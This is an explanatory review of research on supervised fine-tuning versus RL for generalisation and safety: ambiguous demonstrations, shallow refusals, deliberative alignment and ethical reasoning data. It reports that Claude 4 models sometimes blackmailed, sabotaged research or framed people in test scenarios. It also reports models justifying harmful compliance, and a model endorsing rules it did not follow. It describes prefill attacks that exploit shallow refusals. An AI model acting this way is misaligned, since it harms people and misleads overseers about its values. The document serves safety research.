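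### Which disagreements are real

| Study | What changed in the test | SFT demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Rules, card colours and cities | One fixed rule, no long reasoning | SFT got worse and RL improved |
| Lin and colleagues | Rules and difficulty | Varied prompts, reasoning from an RL-trained model | SFT matched or beat RL on most tests |
| Ren and colleagues | Subject | Long, correct reasoning from a larger model, eight passes | SFT improved reasoning in strong base models |
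| Hou and colleagues | Subject | Several answers per problem, mostly from an RL-trained model | SFT matched RL |
| Yu, He and colleagues | Subject, and text instead of images | Reasoning from the same model family | SFT and RL were close |

None of these researchers disputes that SFT on a single fixed prompt can teach a model to ignore the prompt's instructions. Lin and colleagues reproduced that result, then removed most of the problem by changing the data, so the slogan is too broad as a claim about the SFT loss. The mathematics studies did not change the rules of a task, so they do not test the original finding.

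The findings on training length are also compatible. More SFT made models worse at following new rules in the card game, but more SFT on mathematics made them better at programming and science. The card game's training prompt was fixed, so each extra pass reinforced the habit of ignoring it. The mathematics data contained thousands of different problems, with long solutions that took several passes to learn.

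Two experiments conflict on whether SFT can match RL when the answers come only from a stronger model. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on such answers beat GRPO, while Hou and colleagues found that it fell seven points short. The training settings may explain the difference. Hou and colleagues made a single pass over the data at a fifth of the learning rate Ren and colleagues used, so their SFT models may not have finished learning. Training on Hou and colleagues' data with the longer schedule would settle the question.

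The two teams also got different results from repetition, but both make sense if a model benefits from returning to the same problem and benefits more if it sees a different solution each time. Ren and colleagues' model scored 59.9% on science after seeing 2,500 problems eight times, and 46.8% after seeing 20,000 problems once. Hou and colleagues' model saw each problem several times in either case, but it did worse when they reduced the number of different answers and repeated the remaining ones to keep the computation equal.

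### One refusal fits several rules

Conduct is harder to test than arithmetic because a program can check an equation but often can't judge whether a refusal was appropriate. The developer also may not know which situations to try. If a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock without a key and the demonstration is a polite refusal, at least three rules would produce that response.

| Rule that fits the refusal | A tenant locked out of their own flat asks for help | A software agent could finish its task by reading a colleague's private email |
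|---|---|---|
| Refuse questions about opening locks | Refuses | Reads the email |
| Refuse to help users break in | Helps | Reads the email |
| Respect other people's property and privacy | Helps | Leaves the email alone |

A second demonstration, in which the assistant helps the tenant, would eliminate the first rule. But for each such example, the developer has to think of a case where the rules lead to different responses.

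In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model to assign crews to trading routes using 8,192 demonstrations. A dispatcher seeking to maximize profit and one following a charter of rules would have made the same choice in every demonstration, so the examples fit both motives equally well. Before this stage, the researchers had trained the base model on 190 million tokens of documents about either dispatchers who follow the charter or dispatchers who seek profit, a step they call midtraining.

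When the two motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The demonstrations were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. Anthropic reports a similar result with demonstrations about cheese preferences. Models first trained on different documents drew different values from the same demonstrations and applied them to subjects such as art and transport.

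The effect weakened sharply when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. So few replacements could have a large effect because the other 98% of the demonstrations contain no information about which motive to follow. In the first model's demonstrations, profit-seeking fits all 8,192 examples, while charter-following fits only 8,028.

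RL did not help with ambiguous examples either, since rewarding the right choice, like demonstrating it, does not specify the motive behind it. In a test with a Gemma model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34% when followed by SFT, but by only 8% when followed by RL without written reasoning. After RL, the models mostly chose profit. With written reasoning, the model often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them word for word, but then picked the cheaper crew.

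The demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses, and the researchers also tested the two left out. SFT taught the five covered clauses even to a model that had never seen the charter documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time if it had seen the documents and 19% if it hadn't. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone following them. Baines and colleagues warn that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies, which publish little about this kind of training.

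### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. Later papers, including *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, build on this finding.

The SFT loss helps explain this. Suppose a demonstration answers a harmful request with "I can't help with that", and before training the model gives the words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95. The loss pushes up each word's logit with a strength of one minus the word's probability, so the pushes are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The first two words get almost 90% of the total, because the base model already gives the other three high probability once the response has begun "I can't".

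The demonstrations also contain no response in which the assistant starts to comply and then stops. An attacker can exploit this with a prefill attack, writing the beginning of a harmful answer and having the model continue it. As with other mistakes that a demonstrator never makes, a developer can add demonstrations of the recovery. These switch from a harmful opening to a refusal, with the opening masked out of the loss.

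Qi and colleagues mainly studied Llama 2 and Gemma models, whose safety training included RL as well as SFT, so their finding is not evidence against SFT in particular. They also proposed protecting the early tokens during later fine-tuning, so that a customer's training data cannot easily remove the refusals.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how far into a response the effects of DPO training reach, by calculating how strongly training suppressed each of the first 128 tokens in 200 unsafe responses. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a method that presents the training examples in a planned order. The second method also made models more resistant to prefill attacks. How far the effects reach therefore depends partly on how the developer organizes the training.

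A model that continues a harmful answer may still be able to recognize it as harmful. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's internal state at that point. The state distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly as the response got longer. The state at ordinary response tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that refusals are shallow mainly because the model doesn't act on harm after the opening words, even when it can recognize it.

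### Demonstrations that give reasons

A demonstration of a refusal can include the reason for it. In the lock example, the assistant might explain that the neighbour has not agreed to let anyone in. A model that only reacts to the word "lock" would predict this explanation poorly, so training on it favours a model that takes the neighbour's consent into account.

OpenAI introduced a method based on this idea in the 2024 paper *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al.). The developer puts the written safety policy in a model's prompt, and the model writes responses whose chain of thought applies the relevant rules. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and runs SFT on the results, followed by RL. The model learns to recall the policy and reason about it when it is not in the prompt. A follow-up, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), finds that some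 unsafe behaviour survives this training and attributes it to the base model.

Including reasoning in the demonstrations does not by itself make a model safer. Ren and colleagues found that the base models they studied complied with more harmful requests after SFT on mathematics with long reasoning. Justifications such as "for educational purposes" appeared in 67.3% of the models' responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning and 6.3% before training. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including their own refusals.

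In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared demonstrations with and without ethical reasoning. They used fictional scenarios where a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude 4 models had sometimes done such things. Until then, nearly all of their training in good conduct had consisted of ordinary chat, without software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good conduct partly depended on a surface detail.

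The table shows how often Sonnet 4 took the harmful action after different kinds of SFT.

| Demonstrations | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more discussion of ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

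Demonstrating the right action had only a small effect, even though the training scenarios closely resembled the test. The strongest evidence that something more general carried over comes from the advice data, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using any tools.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers' quality, though. Claude drafted each response in the advice data and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

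A good score on familiar scenarios is also weak evidence of good behaviour in unfamiliar ones. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it can hide a problem without fixing it. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, so its improvement is less likely to be limited to scenarios like those in the test.

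Asking a model about its principles is not a reliable substitute for such tests. In the shipping experiment, the charter-trained model with 2% conflicting demonstrations described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the version without them, but it followed the charter 13% of the time, compared with 90% for the other version. The difference was clearest when Baines and colleagues raised the price of the crew that the charter required. The version without conflicting demonstrations kept choosing that crew, while the other followed the charter less and less as the price rose.
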